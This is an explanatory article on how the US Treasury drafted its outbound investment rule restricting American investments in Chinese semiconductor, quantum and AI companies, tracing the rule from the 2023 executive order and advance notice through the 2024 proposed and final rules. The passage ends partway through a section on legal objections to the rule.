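# How the US Treasury wrote its outbound investment rule, 2023 to 2024

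## The executive order and the advance notice of August 2023

The US outbound investment rule is a Treasury Department regulation that bars Americans from making certain investments in Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum technology or artificial intelligence, and requires them to report certain others. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14105 (the Outbound Order) on 9 August 2023, directing the Treasury to write the rule. The Treasury published an advance notice with ideas and questions that month, a full draft (the proposed rule) in June 2024, and the final rule in October 2024, which took effect on 2 January 2025.

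US governments had generally favoured open inbound and outbound investment. According to the law firm Covington's briefing *Treasury Department Issues Proposed Rule to Implement Outbound Investment Executive Order* (2024), no major Western democracy had previously tried to control outbound investment for national security reasons. South Korea and Taiwan already had limited controls.

### What the existing tools missed

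The US government had two main ways of keeping sensitive technology from China. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a panel of government agencies, reviews some foreign purchases of American businesses. Export controls, which the Commerce Department runs, limit the goods, software and technical knowledge that may leave the country. Neither applied to an American venture capitalist who bought a tenth of a chip start-up in Beijing, as long as she sent no controlled technology with the money.

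Sarah Bauerle Danzman and Emily Kilcrease found no legal bar on investing in Huawei, they wrote in the Atlantic Council's *Sand in the Silicon* (2022), even though the Commerce Department had put the telecoms company on its Entity List, which generally cuts a firm off from American technology. A separate sanctions programme did restrict investment in certain Chinese defence and surveillance companies, but it covered only publicly traded securities, not venture capital or joint ventures.

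Congress had seen part of this gap in 2018, when it rewrote the law on CFIUS. Some lawmakers feared that joint ventures in China were handing over American technology, so an early draft would have let the committee review outbound investments too. After businesses objected, Congress weakened or dropped the outbound provisions and tightened export controls instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). That choice made sense if leaked technology was the only problem.

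### The intangible-benefits argument

Bauerle Danzman, a political scientist who had worked on CFIUS cases at the State Department, argued that it was not the whole problem. Her September 2022 testimony, printed in the Senate Banking Committee's *Examining Outbound Investment* (2023), is the fullest early statement of what the Treasury later called "intangible benefits," the things an investor brings besides money.

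Venture capitalists, she explained, advise founders, often sit on the board, and introduce the company to customers and financiers they know. Others can infer from their investment that the company has passed a serious inspection. They also have a strong incentive to attract more investors, since their own profit depends on the next funding round. Local firms that join multinationals' supply chains learn quality control and how foreign markets work. She and Kilcrease gave the example of a chip factory, which needs experienced managers as well as machines and capital to run well, and an export licence cannot control the managers' experience.

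Biden adopted this reasoning in the order. The intangible benefits he listed are standing and prominence, managerial assistance, investment and talent networks, market access, and easier access to further financing. In its fact sheet, *President Biden Issues Executive Order Addressing United States Investments* (2023), the Treasury also connected this reasoning to export controls. The United States already restricted exports of many of these technologies to China, and an American investor who helped a Chinese firm learn to make them at home would undermine those restrictions.

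If the danger lies mainly in the help that investors give Chinese firms, a rule should focus far more on venture investors with board seats than on savers who own Chinese shares through index funds. Some members of Congress disagreed, arguing that passive money also supports Chinese firms in strategic sectors.

Senator Pat Toomey, the senior Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, doubted the need for any new programme. He pointed out at the committee's hearing that the Commerce Department could already block transfers of blueprints and procedural know-how, including those made as part of an investment. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had spoken of investments that "circumvent the spirit of export controls", and Toomey replied that a spirit is hard to define. He was right about blueprints, but it is much harder to see how an export licence could cover an introduction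 to a customer or the reputation that a famous investor lends.

The evidence of scale was the weaker part of the case. By Bauerle Danzman's figures, American companies held about $118 billion of direct investment in China, 1.8 per cent of their direct investment abroad. American venture capitalists had put about $60 billion into Chinese start-ups since 2010, against $1.28 trillion at home, and direct investment of all kinds had been falling since a peak between 2015 and 2018. The available data did not show how much of the money went to chip research and how much to unrelated projects such as theme parks. The research she cited shows that foreign investors help local firms and that venture capital has mattered greatly to American start-ups. It is plausible that American investment also helps China develop military technology, but this was an inference, and a year later the Treasury was still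 asking the public whether anyone had studied the costs and benefits.

### Bills that came first

Senator Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat, introduced the National Critical Capabilities Defense Act in 2020 and later worked on it with John Cornyn, a Texas Republican. Casey was mainly concerned about supply chains. The pandemic had left Americans short of protective equipment and computer chips, and he wanted the government to screen deals that moved critical production to hostile countries. Rhodium Group's *An Outbound Investment Screening* (2022) analysed a version that would have set up a committee under the US Trade Representative. According to C4ISRNET's *Congress may tighten scrutiny of US investment in defense technologies* (2022), the House of Representatives passed that version in February 2022 as part of a larger bill, and the committee would have had the power to review and block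 deals.

Bauerle Danzman and Kilcrease thought this was the wrong tool. Blocking a factory in China does not make the same factory profitable in Ohio, and much of the supply chain had already moved abroad. In June 2022 the sponsors released a revised bill, which they described as narrower. Senate negotiators still left it out of that summer's package of chip subsidies, which Flicker, Wang and colleagues (2022) considered a significant blow in *Despite Setbacks, Strong Support Remains for “Outbound CFIUS” Legislation*. Manak (2022) explained in *Outbound Investment Screening Waits in the Wings* that what survived was a condition barring chipmakers that took the subsidies from materially expanding their manufacturing capacity in China, with exceptions for older types of chip.

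Casey and Cornyn then proposed a much milder measure, which the Senate voted 91 to 6 to add to the annual defence bill on 25 July 2023. It would have required investors to tell the Treasury about deals in six technology sectors at least 14 days before completion, but would have given the government no power to stop them. This proposal did not become law either. Congress did not pass a statute setting up a programme to restrict outbound investment until December 2025.

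Meanwhile the White House had been preparing to act without Congress, by executive order. Toomey told the 2022 hearing that an order was no substitute for a law and would probably put no limit on the technologies a president could add later. Thomas Feddo, who had overseen CFIUS at the Treasury, called an order a mistake. Bauerle Danzman thought it was a good first step because it left room to experiment, and she noted that CFIUS had begun with an executive order in 1975. Cornyn said he far preferred legislation, but that same week he joined Casey and the Democratic leaders of both chambers in a letter urging Biden to go ahead.

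The administration was divided as well. According to *Insight into the Senate's Outbound Investment Mechanism*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, Sullivan and other security officials wanted a strong order, while the Commerce and Treasury departments warned that American firms would lose business to Asian and European rivals. Treasury, which had argued for restraint, was given the job of writing the rule.

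### What Biden ordered

The order's legal basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president regulate certain transactions after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. In the Outbound Order, the White House's *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023), Biden found that the threat was the progress of "countries of concern" in technologies critical to their military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. He described American investment as something that risked making this threat worse, rather than as the threat itself. An annex names one country of concern, China, together with Hong Kong and Macau. Bauerle Danzman and Kilcrease had judged a year earlier that IEEPA would be sufficient for such a programme, though a statute would be a more solid basis.

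Biden's executive order set the rule's basic structure. The Treasury had to require "US persons" to report some transactions and forbid them to make others. A US person is a citizen or permanent resident, a company organised under US law (with its foreign branches), or anyone in the United States. The order covered transactions with a "covered foreign person", broadly a person or company of a country of concern that engages in listed activities in one of three sectors: semiconductors and microelectronics, quantum information technologies, and artificial intelligence. The Treasury was to require reports on transactions involving technologies that may contribute to the threat, and prohibit those involving technologies that pose a "particularly acute" one.

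The order also allowed, but did not require, the Treasury to hold American parents responsible for the deals of foreign companies they control, force an investor to divest from a prohibited deal, and exempt deals in the national interest. Within a year of the rule taking effect, the Treasury had to consider whether to add or remove technologies within the three sectors. Only the president could add a sector or country. This only partly addressed Toomey's concern about open-ended growth, because a president can amend an executive order at any time.

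### How an advance notice works

Biden also required "public notice and comment", the usual way of making federal regulations. An agency publishes the full draft text as a proposed rule, considers the public's comments, makes whatever changes it thinks right and publishes a final rule with its reasons. An agency that is still unsure what to draft can publish an advance notice first. The Treasury called this an "optional step" in its press release *Treasury Seeks Public Comment on Implementation of Executive Order Addressing U.S. Investments* (2023). An advance notice binds nobody. It lets investors and their lawyers object while changes are still easy to make, and it lets officials collect facts they lack.

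The Treasury Department's advance notice, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023), came out on the same day as the executive order. It contained 83 numbered questions, and comments were due by 28 September 2023.

### The first design

The Treasury's most important choice was not to review deals case by case. CFIUS examines individual deals, and Casey's committee would have done the same. Under the Treasury's plan, investors would decide for themselves whether a deal was prohibited, notifiable or neither, and would face penalties if they got it wrong. The government would review a deal in advance only when someone asked for a national interest exemption, which the Treasury meant to grant in exceptional circumstances.

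Because investors can only judge what they can find out, the Treasury's rule would apply only to those who knew that a deal was covered, or who should have known it from public information and a reasonable amount of checking. Investors would have to report notifiable deals within 30 days after closing, whereas the Senate's version had called for reports beforehand. The reports were meant to show officials where American money was going.

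The Treasury Department considered four types of "covered transaction":

- buying equity, or a right that may turn into equity, in a covered foreign person
- lending to one, where the debt can convert into equity
- a greenfield investment, meaning a new business built from scratch, that could result in a covered foreign person
- a joint venture, anywhere in the world, that is formed with a covered foreign person or could produce one

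The rule would not cover ordinary bank loans, patent licences, purchases of raw materials or research between universities, provided nobody used them to evade it.

Then came the "excepted transactions", deals of the four types that the Treasury thought less risky. Here the intangible-benefits argument did most of the work:

- Publicly traded securities, and holdings in index funds, mutual funds and exchange-traded funds. These rarely bring a company anything besides money.
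- Some investments by a limited partner, who puts money into a fund but does not manage it. The partner could have no influence over the fund's decisions or the Chinese company's, and the sum had to stay below a threshold still to be set.
- Buying out everything that covered foreign persons own in a business or assets outside China, which ends any reason to help them.
- Transfers from an American parent to its own subsidiary in China, so as not to disrupt businesses already running there.
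- Payments that an investor had bound itself to make before the date of the order.

An investor would lose either of the first two exceptions by gaining rights beyond the standard protections of a minority shareholder, such as a seat on the Chinese company's board or the right to send an observer.

The limited-partner threshold fits the theory less neatly than the rest, because a partner who only provides money gives no advice and attends no board meetings. The Treasury argued that a very large investor may confer standing just by being involved, so size could serve as a proxy for influence. It proposed no figure, and asked whether to measure the investment, the investor's total assets or the partner's share of the fund.

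The last part of the design covered Americans who work for foreign funds. Such a fund is not a US person, so it could invest in China freely even if an American made the decisions. The Treasury planned to use its optional power to forbid US persons from "knowingly directing" a foreign fund's deal that would be prohibited if an American made it. Directing meant ordering, deciding on or approving the deal, or otherwise causing it to happen.

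Six scenarios showed when the ban would apply to an American. In the first, an American general partner manages a foreign fund that makes such a deal, and the ban applies to him. In the sixth, an American sits on the committee that approves all of a foreign fund's investments but recuses himself from this one. He does not violate the ban when the fund goes ahead. Because the ban would depend on a person's part in the particular decision, an American could keep a senior job at a fund that invested in Chinese chipmakers.

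The Treasury received 60 letters in reply, and it took until June 2024 to turn them and its own ideas into a draft.

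## The proposed rule of June 2024 and the comments behind it

Many of the 60 letters came from business associations. The US-China Business Council (USCBC 2023) wrote on behalf of more than 270 American companies. The association of Hong Kong's private equity and venture capital firms (HKVCA 2023) wrote at the invitation of the Treasury's representative there. ICI (2023), which represents investment funds, wanted the Treasury to calibrate the rule carefully and clarify how fund managers should apply it. *Comments on Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies*, by researchers at Georgetown University's CSET, discussed the advantages of clear indicators for when an investment conveys intangible benefits.

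Two other associations commented on the design almost clause by clause: SIFMA (2023), which represents securities firms, banks and asset managers, and the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA). In *National Venture Capital Association Comments on Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2023), the NVCA supported the aim of keeping intangible benefits away from Chinese military technology but objected to the plan's cost and vagueness.

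The Treasury issued its proposed rule on 21 June 2024, with 13 worked examples and 25 more questions for the public. Investors would still have to judge for themselves whether the rule covered their deals.

### What the commenters won

The advance notice had an exception for publicly traded securities, based on a definition in American securities law. SIFMA wanted it to cover securities that trade on an exchange or "over the counter" (directly between dealers) in any country, and suggested copying the wording from the sanctions on Chinese defence and surveillance companies. The Treasury Department agreed, because its reason for the exception applied wherever the exchange was. The proposed rule therefore defines what Americans may buy with the same wording that the sanctions use to define what they may not.

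SIFMA also wanted the exception to cover shares bought in a company's initial public offering, since the same investor could buy them on the market shortly afterwards. The Treasury did not add this to the draft.

The comments on reporting mainly kept the Treasury from adopting stricter requirements. It had leaned towards requiring reports within 30 days after closing, but had asked whether to require them before closing. Commenters replied that this could delay deals, and the Treasury kept the 30-day deadline. Investors could still file earlier.

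The Treasury shortened the reports that investors would have to file. The advance notice's list had included the Chinese company's research, business plans and government relationships, as well as the American investor's plans for growth. The Treasury dropped those items after commenters warned that some of the information would be hard to obtain and that requiring it might deter investors from legal deals. The reports would still cover the reason for the deal, its value, the investor's stake and board seats, the Chinese company's managers, and what the company does and for whom. Investors would also have to keep their contracts, pitch decks and due diligence files for ten years and provide them on request, so the Treasury could still obtain much of the information it had dropped from the reports.

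The ban on Americans "knowingly directing" a foreign company's prohibited deal changed more. SIFMA feared that foreign financial firms would stop hiring Americans for decision-making jobs. It asked the Treasury to limit the ban to people who have the authority to make decisions and use it in the prohibited deal. CSET also raised the ban's breadth.

The Treasury took up most of SIFMA's idea, saying it wanted a clear standard that would spare junior and administrative staff. It dropped the advance notice's catch-all about otherwise causing a deal to happen, and limited the ban to officers, directors, senior advisers and others with senior authority. Substantial participation in the decision is enough to break the rule, even if the person doesn't have the final word. In one example, an American executive at a foreign company joins the discussions about buying shares in a private Chinese developer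 of quantum computers. She breaks the rule by voting in favour, knowing that an American could not legally make the purchase. She would not have broken it if she had recused herself. The advance notice had described recusal as a scenario, and the Treasury now wrote it into the regulation, but asked whether a recused person must also stay out of the negotiations and the later oversight of the investment.

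### What the Treasury refused

SIFMA asked for a public list of companies that were clearly covered foreign persons. The Treasury replied that a list would change constantly, miss young companies, and encourage listed ones to restructure. It added that limiting the rule to listed companies would leave out some that should be covered. That does not answer SIFMA, which had asked for a list as an aid, not as the limit of the rule. The difficulty of keeping the list current is a more persuasive objection, and investors might well have treated any unlisted company as safe.

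Commenters also asked for a minimum size of covered activity. SIFMA imagined a Chinese bank that spends 99 per cent of its operating budget on banking and 1 per cent on a quantum network for secure communications. The whole bank would be a covered foreign person, and an American could not buy a private stake in it even if the purchase had nothing to do with quantum technology. The Treasury refused on the grounds that an activity's share of a company's finances is a poor guide to the activity's military importance. That is true, since 1 per cent of a large bank's budget could pay for a serious laboratory, but the Treasury did not explain how an investor in the bank's ordinary business would help the laboratory.

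Some commenters wanted to remove "any person in the United States" from the definition of a US person. If the phrase stayed, a foreign investor who signed papers while changing planes in New York would fall under the rule. The Treasury kept the phrase, which came from Biden's order. It was concerned that foreigners who gain knowledge and contacts while living in America could pass them on. It also thought that travellers could plan around the problem. It clarified that a foreign employer would not become a US person merely because one of its staff was in the country.

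SIFMA and NVCA proposed an exception for any passive investor with a small stake, perhaps up to 10 per cent, and no say in the company. NVCA argued that the Treasury's own reasoning required this, because a venture fund that only supplies money is as harmless as a limited partner that does the same. The Treasury did not adopt the idea. NVCA's argument was logical, but a well-known fund lends its reputation to a start-up even without a board seat, and officials would struggle to detect informal advice.

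NVCA also worried about companies that Chinese students start in America or allied countries. It suggested exempting young companies outside China through their first three funding rounds if most of their non-founder investors were free of Chinese ownership and government influence. The Treasury did not include this exemption. In one of its examples, six Chinese citizens without American citizenship or residence each own 10 per cent of a company based outside China. Their combined 60 per cent makes the company a "person of a country of concern", and Americans would face restrictions on investing in it if it worked on a listed technology.

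### What an investor has to know

Investors must classify their own deals, so they need to know how much checking is enough. In the draft, the Treasury defined knowledge as actually knowing a fact, being aware that it is highly probable, or having "reason to know" it. An investor that fails to make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" may have reason to know whatever the inquiry would have revealed.

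To judge an inquiry, officials would consider:

- the questions the investor and its lawyers asked the company
- the contractual assurances they obtained or tried to obtain
- their efforts to find relevant public and non-public information, and whether it was consistent
- their use of public and commercial databases
- whether they ignored warning signs, such as evasive answers, or deliberately avoided learning something

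Suppose an American fund asks a Chinese start-up whether it designs chips, gets a written assurance that it does not, and finds nothing to the contrary. If the start-up lied, the Treasury would not ordinarily hold the fund liable, but it could if the fund had never asked. Careless checking is not a separate offence, so a fund that never asked would not violate the rule by investing in a company the rule did not cover.

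An investor that learned only after closing that a deal was notifiable or prohibited would have to report it within 30 days and explain why it had not known earlier. Despite the report, the Treasury could still conclude that the investor had known before closing.

SIFMA had wanted a lighter duty for banks that only assist with a deal. They would rely on information they get in the ordinary course of business, as the Treasury already allows under some of its sanctions. The Treasury left this standard out of the draft because it wanted to stay free to look into each case, which it thought would make evasion harder.

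NVCA had asked for model questions and contract terms that the Treasury would accept as sufficient. The list of factors is useful, but an investor cannot copy it into a contract. NVCA called the required checks a "regulatory tax" because venture investors would have to question every company they backed, even though the great majority had no Chinese connection.

The Treasury's cost estimate does not really answer this complaint. Its data showed 180 American investors making about 318 deals in China's chip, AI and quantum sectors from 2021 to 2023, or 106 a year. It doubled the yearly figure to allow for missing deals and assumed at most 40 hours of extra checking for each. The total, including reading the rule and filing reports, came to between $2.8 million and $6.1 million a year. NVCA was concerned about tens of thousands of investments that would be checked and found to fall outside the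 rule. The Treasury acknowledged that some investors would pay for such checks, but its estimate probably left most of them out.

### More kinds of transaction

Alongside these concessions, the Treasury extended the rule to more deals. The largest addition covered Americans' investments as limited partners in foreign funds. The advance notice had mentioned indirect investments and an exception for some limited partners, but the draft made these investments a separate type of covered transaction with three conditions. The fund must not be a US person, the American must know when investing that the fund will probably invest in Chinese companies in the three sectors, and the fund must then make a deal that the rule would cover if an American made it.

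In the Treasury Department's example, an American puts money into Company M, a new foreign fund that has not yet invested in anything. Its manager has mostly backed AI companies in a country of concern, and its prospectus mentions such companies. A year after it finishes raising money, Company M makes a covered deal. Because the American had reason to know this was likely, the original investment becomes a covered transaction too, which it would not have been without the fund's deal. If that deal is prohibited, the American has broken the rule because of a decision someone else made.

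The change also bears on NVCA's argument about competition. NVCA had warned that foreign funds would advertise their freedom to invest in any promising company and draw investors away from American funds. Under the draft, that freedom would be less useful to American investors, though foreign investors could still benefit from it.

SIFMA had asked whether the rule would apply when an investor acquires an instrument that converts into shares or when the instrument converts. The Treasury proposed to cover both events, so an investor would have to report a notifiable investment twice. Officials had considered covering only one, but a company may start or stop designing chips between acquisition and conversion, so either choice could produce the wrong result.

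Greenfield investments, such as buying land in China to build a chip design centre, were already covered. The Treasury added "brownfield" investments, such as buying an ordinary factory and refitting it to make chip-packaging equipment. SIFMA had complained that the advance notice's test, whether an investment "could" produce a covered company, was too vague. The Treasury replaced it with a test of what the investor knows or intends. The new test is clearer but can cover more in one respect, because a buyer who intends to convert a business makes a covered transaction even if the conversion never takes place.

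SIFMA had proposed that the Treasury follow the CFIUS rules and cover only loans that give the lender rights like a shareholder's. The Treasury accordingly added loans that let the lender appoint directors or make management decisions, alongside loans that can convert into shares. An ordinary loan secured by shares would stay outside the rule, but seizing those shares after a default would be covered. SIFMA had asked for an exception for such seizures, which the Treasury granted only to banks that take part in a group loan without leading it and cannot act against the borrower on their own.

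The draft would also let the Treasury secretary designate countries that address the risks of outbound investment themselves, and exempt certain kinds of deals involving their people and companies. The secretary would consider which technologies a country's own outbound investment controls covered, and might also consider its export controls and its cooperation with the United States. The Treasury hoped the exception would encourage allies to adopt controls, which would also ease its earlier worry about foreign rivals taking business from US investors. The draft named no countries and left the detailed criteria for later.

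### The ownership tests

An American can invest in a Chinese chip company by buying shares in another company that owns part of it. The advance notice would have treated a parent company as a covered foreign person if Chinese subsidiaries or branches engaged in listed activities accounted for more than half of its revenue, net income, capital expenditure or operating expenses. In the proposed rule, the Treasury kept this threshold but extended the test to companies with any shareholding, voting interest or board seat in such a Chinese business, or with contractual power over its management.

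In its example, Company J owns 10 per cent of each of two Chinese companies, K and L, both engaged in covered activities. J gets 30 per cent of its net income from K and 21 per cent from L. The total is 51 per cent, so J is a covered foreign person, even if it is based in America or Europe.

The Treasury then changed the example so that K accounts for none of J's net income but for 30 per cent of its capital expenditure, while L still accounts for 21 per cent of net income. An investor may not add shares of different financial measures, and neither figure is above 50 per cent by itself, so J is not covered.

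The Treasury reasoned that help given to a company so dependent on Chinese technology firms would probably reach those firms. This is plausible for a holding company that exists to own one chipmaker, but less obvious for J, which owns only a tenth of K and a tenth of L and may have little contact with their managers.

A separate test decides when an American parent is responsible for a foreign company's deals. The advance notice set the threshold at an ownership interest of 50 per cent or more. SIFMA objected that owning a company is not the same as controlling it, and asked the Treasury to look at votes. The proposed rule treats a foreign company as a "controlled foreign entity" if an American holds more than 50 per cent of its voting shares or of the votes on its board. It does the same if the American is the company's general partner or managing member or, where the company is an investment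 fund, its adviser. An American with exactly half the votes would therefore not be responsible for the company's deals unless one of the other tests applied.

When the American holds a stake in one company through another, the calculation depends on whether she controls the intermediate company. If she holds 25 per cent of Company C, and C holds 60 per cent of Company D, her share of D is 25 per cent of 60 per cent, or 15 per cent, and she does not control it. If she held more than half of C, the whole 60 per cent would count as hers, and she would control D. She would then have to take "all reasonable steps", such as training staff and auditing internal controls, to prevent D from making prohibited deals, and she would have to report D's notifiable deals.

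SIFMA wanted Treasury to use the voting test for Chinese ownership as well, but Treasury did not. A company outside China counts as Chinese if people or companies from China hold at least half of its shares, its votes or its board votes.

### Two limits for limited partners

The Treasury had still not decided how large a limited partner's investment could be before it lost its exception, so it offered the public two alternatives. Under Alternate 1, the investment would qualify if the partner was passive and committed no more than 50 per cent of the fund's total assets. A partner that committed more could keep the exception by obtaining a binding promise that the fund would not use the partner's money for a prohibited deal. Under Alternate 2, the commitment could not exceed $1 million.

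Suppose an American university commits $5 million to a $100 million foreign fund known for investing in Chinese AI companies, and has no say in the fund's decisions. Its commitment is 5 per cent of the fund's assets, which is far below the first limit but five times the second limit. The table adds two other cases.

| Commitment | Fund's assets | Share of assets | Alternate 1 (50 per cent) | Alternate 2 ($1 million) |
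|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $100 million | 5% | Excepted if passive | Not excepted |
| $60 million | $100 million | 60% | Excepted if passive and with the binding promise | Not excepted |
| $800,000 | $1.5 million | 53% | Excepted if passive and with the binding promise | Excepted |

Losing the exception would affect the university only once the fund made a covered deal. If that deal was notifiable, the university would have 30 days from the fund's purchase to report it. If it was prohibited, the university would be in violation.

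The Treasury defended the percentage limit by pointing to "anchor" investors, whose money matters so much to a fund that they can influence its choices. The arguments for $1 million were that a larger commitment might raise the Chinese company's standing and that a fixed sum is easy to apply. Alternate 1 requires a partner to examine its rights in some detail, although the Treasury agreed to SIFMA's request not to count a seat on an advisory committee against the partner if the committee has no control over investments.

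The percentage limit is the better measure of influence over a fund, but it would let a passive partner put $500 million into a $1 billion fund, a sum that could lend prestige. The $1 million limit is too strict, since few Chinese companies would gain much standing from a university's $5 million in someone else's fund. The Treasury Department had said in the advance notice that it would set the threshold "at a high level", but $1 million is very low for an institutional investor. NVCA had already called dollar tests unhelpful because start-ups raise such different amounts.

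The Treasury asked commenters which limit they preferred and requested data on how many investments each would exempt. They had until 4 August 2024 to respond. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote a day after the deadline and thanked officials for a draft that reflected its earlier feedback.

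## The final rule of October 2024 and what became of it

The Treasury received more than 40 letters on the proposed rule and issued the final rule on 28 October 2024, twelve weeks after the comment deadline. In the preamble, the explanation printed before the regulation, it answered the letters point by point without naming their writers. The Treasury kept the draft's structure. Most of the changes it accepted narrowed or clarified particular provisions, but on limited partners it adopted neither of the two limits it had offered.

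### How much checking is enough

Commenters again asked for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish investors who took certain steps, such as asking a standard set of questions or getting a written warranty. They pointed out that checks are hard to carry out in China, that often only the target company has the information, and that venture deals close quickly.

The commenters had wanted a checklist they could complete before investing. The Treasury refused because it thought deals differ too much for one set of steps. Instead it added a paragraph, section 850.104(d), under which officials judge an investor's inquiry by the "totality of relevant facts and circumstances". If a Chinese start-up refuses to give a warranty, for example, officials will also look at what else the investor asked and found when they decide whether the investor had reason to know that the deal was covered. This helps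 investors who run into real obstacles, but it describes only how officials will judge their inquiries afterwards.

Some smaller edits are more useful in practice. Investors do not have to read all the public information about a company. They generally need to examine only the target or another party to the deal, such as a joint venture partner, though they may also have to look at the target's owners and subsidiaries to classify it. One commenter wanted officials to consider only information the investor already had, but the Treasury thought this would encourage "purposeful blindness".

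When the rule came out, the maximum civil penalty for violating it was $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever was greater. The Treasury can also force an investor to divest. It treats voluntary disclosure as a mitigating factor, but it declined to set up an appeals process.

The Treasury also refused again to publish a list of covered foreign persons. It added that a list could mislead, since an American may be free to buy a few publicly traded shares in a company but not a controlling stake. But the final rule lets senior officials disclose confidential information in the national interest, and one of the Treasury's examples was naming companies it had found to be covered. It expected to make such disclosures rarely.

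Treasury also would not give advisory opinions on individual deals, because it considered them a poor use of its investment office's resources. It promised general guidance on its website instead. In December 2025, for example, it published seven more answers to frequently asked questions, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *New guidance on OISP's publicly traded securities exception and the COINS Act* (2026).

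### The limit for limited partners

No commenter preferred the draft's $1 million limit to the alternative of 50 per cent of a fund's assets. One checked a random sample of 400 limited-partner investments in its funds and found that 255 were above $1 million. Supporters of the percentage limit argued that a partner's influence depends on its share of the fund. Two commenters said any dollar limit should be much higher, perhaps $20 million.

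The Treasury set the limit at $2 million. It also allowed a partner to invest any amount if it first obtains a binding contractual assurance that the fund will not use the partner's money for deals that would be prohibited for an American. To avoid the reporting duty as well, the partner needs an assurance that also covers notifiable deals.

In the earlier example, the university that commits $5 million to a $100 million foreign fund is over the limit, so it needs the assurance. If the fund then buys shares in a Chinese chip company with other partners' money, the university has not broken the rule. The Treasury expected that the university would receive none of the returns from that purchase.

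The Treasury rejected the percentage limit because it would have let very large investments through, and because a Chinese company could use its connection with a well-known institution to attract other investors even if the institution stayed passive. That is a reasonable objection to 50 per cent, but it does not explain why $2 million is the right figure. The exact figure matters much less because of the assurance, but the preamble gives no evidence that a $3 million investor gives a company noticeably more standing than a $2 million one.

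One commenter called the assurance a loophole unless it bound all of the fund's money. The objection has some merit, since the university's $5 million can pay for permitted deals and free other partners' money for the chip company. The Treasury argued that a partner with no money in the company has little opportunity or reason to help it. This reasoning fits the intangible-benefits argument fairly well, though the fund can still mention the university's name when it negotiates.

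The Treasury also confirmed that an American does not make a covered transaction by becoming a limited partner in an American fund. The fund is a US person and must follow the rule itself.

### Other changes to the exceptions

Several of the other requests succeeded, at least in part:

- **Derivatives.** Americans may buy derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price. The contract must not give them a right to acquire a covered foreign person's equity or assets, or any rights that go with equity.
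- **Employee share awards.** An American who works for a Chinese chip designer may accept shares or options as pay, and may exercise the options. The Treasury reasoned that employees generally do not supply capital in this way, and that a ban could harm their careers and finances.
- **Syndicated loans.** The draft excepted banks that seized shares after a default on a group loan, as long as they had no "lead role". The Treasury replaced this phrase with the industry's own term, "syndication agent". It refused to include lenders other than banks, because banks usually take shares only to sell them.
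- **Earlier commitments.** For payments that investors had already bound themselves to make, the Treasury moved the cut-off date from 9 August 2023 to 2 January 2025, when the rule took effect, after commenters raised questions of fairness.

The last exception covers money promised to a fund that will choose its investments later, but not a contract to buy into a particular company. An American who signed such a contract in December 2024 and completed the purchase in January 2025 had to comply with the rule.

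Lenders gained another concession outside the exceptions. Seizing shares pledged as security is now a covered transaction only if the lender knew, when it made or bought the loan, that the shares were in a covered foreign person. Shares pledged before the rule took effect are exempt.

The Treasury made a similar change for instruments that convert into shares, so the rule covers a conversion only if the investor acquired the instrument on or after 2 January 2025. An investor who buys a convertible note from then on, in a company whose work is permitted, still cannot convert it if the company later moves into prohibited work. One commenter argued that venture firms start helping a company as soon as they hold such a note, so conversion brings the company no new benefit. The Treasury replied that conversion still creates a direct channel for such help, and that investors could negotiate promises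 about the company's future activities.

Treasury made no concession on public offerings in the final rule. A bank makes a covered transaction if it buys a covered company's shares to resell them in the company's initial public offering, but not if it only provides services.

### Clearer tests for companies and executives

The draft treated a company as a covered foreign person if Chinese technology businesses in which it had a stake accounted for more than half of its revenue or another financial measure. Commenters complained that they would have to trace every small holding. The Treasury decided to ignore any Chinese business that contributes less than $50,000 to that measure, as well as publicly traded shares that an American could have bought under the exception.

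Suppose a company holds private stakes in two Chinese chip designers and has revenue of $200,000, of which $90,000 comes from one designer and $40,000 from the other. Together they account for 65 per cent of its revenue. Under the final rule only the $90,000 counts, which is 45 per cent of the full $200,000, so the company is not covered by the revenue test.

For new businesses and conversions of existing ones, the Treasury changed the draft's test from what an investor "intends" to what it "plans". Officials will look for evidence such as business plans, correspondence with the target and presentations to investors. A joint venture counts only if the American investor knows that the venture itself will engage in a covered activity or plans to, so the investor's hope is not enough if the partner does not share it.

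The ban on Americans "knowingly directing" a foreign company's prohibited deal became narrower too. The Treasury removed senior advisers from the list of people considered to have the authority to do this, leaving officers, directors and others with executive responsibilities. It also specified that recusal protects an executive only if she takes no part in deciding on or recommending the deal, working on its documents or negotiating with the target. She may help to oversee the investment after it closes.

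### Was the rule too broad?

Some commenters wanted an exception for small stakes. One suggested exempting stakes below 5 per cent, and another investments of up to $10 million that bought no more than 5 per cent. The Treasury replied that a young company may want an investor's approval and contacts as much as its money, so a small investment can still bring it large benefits.

Treasury gave a better answer than before to those who wanted the rule to apply only above a minimum amount of covered activity. It argued that help such as standing or access to finance benefits the whole company and can't be confined to the harmless parts. This argument is persuasive for a start-up with one management team, but weaker for a large bank, whose quantum researchers may gain very little from one more shareholder.

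Other critics attacked the reporting requirement. One said it would not address the threat described in the Outbound Order, and several wanted to remove it. In a direct sense the first critic was right, because reporting a deal does not stop the Chinese company from receiving the investor's help. The Treasury replied that reports would show officials how much Americans were investing and in what, and help them decide whether to change the rule. It also presented reporting as the milder alternative to a ban. Gathering information is a sensible reason to require reports for a while, particularly as the government had such poor data, but it makes the reports' value depend on whether officials learn from them.

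Another commenter said the rule rested on unsupported assumptions about China's government and companies. The Treasury answered by quoting Biden's finding that countries of concern exploit or can exploit American investments. The finding explains why the Treasury had to write a rule, but quoting it adds no evidence that it is correct.

### The legal objection

One commenter argued that the Treasury had no authority to issue the rule. IEEPA, the emergency-powers law behind the Outbound Order, does not let a president restrict the import or export of "information or informational materials". The Treasury had said it was worried that investors would bring expertise and professional contacts. The commenter argued that this was sharing information, which the government could restrict only where espionage or export control laws already did.

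The commenter also objected to the choice of official in charge, the assistant secretary for investment security. Congress created that post in the 2018 law that reformed CFIUS and required the holder's duties to be "principally related" to CFIUS. The commenter argued that running an outbound programme would break this requirement, and that staff hired under the same law faced a similar restriction.

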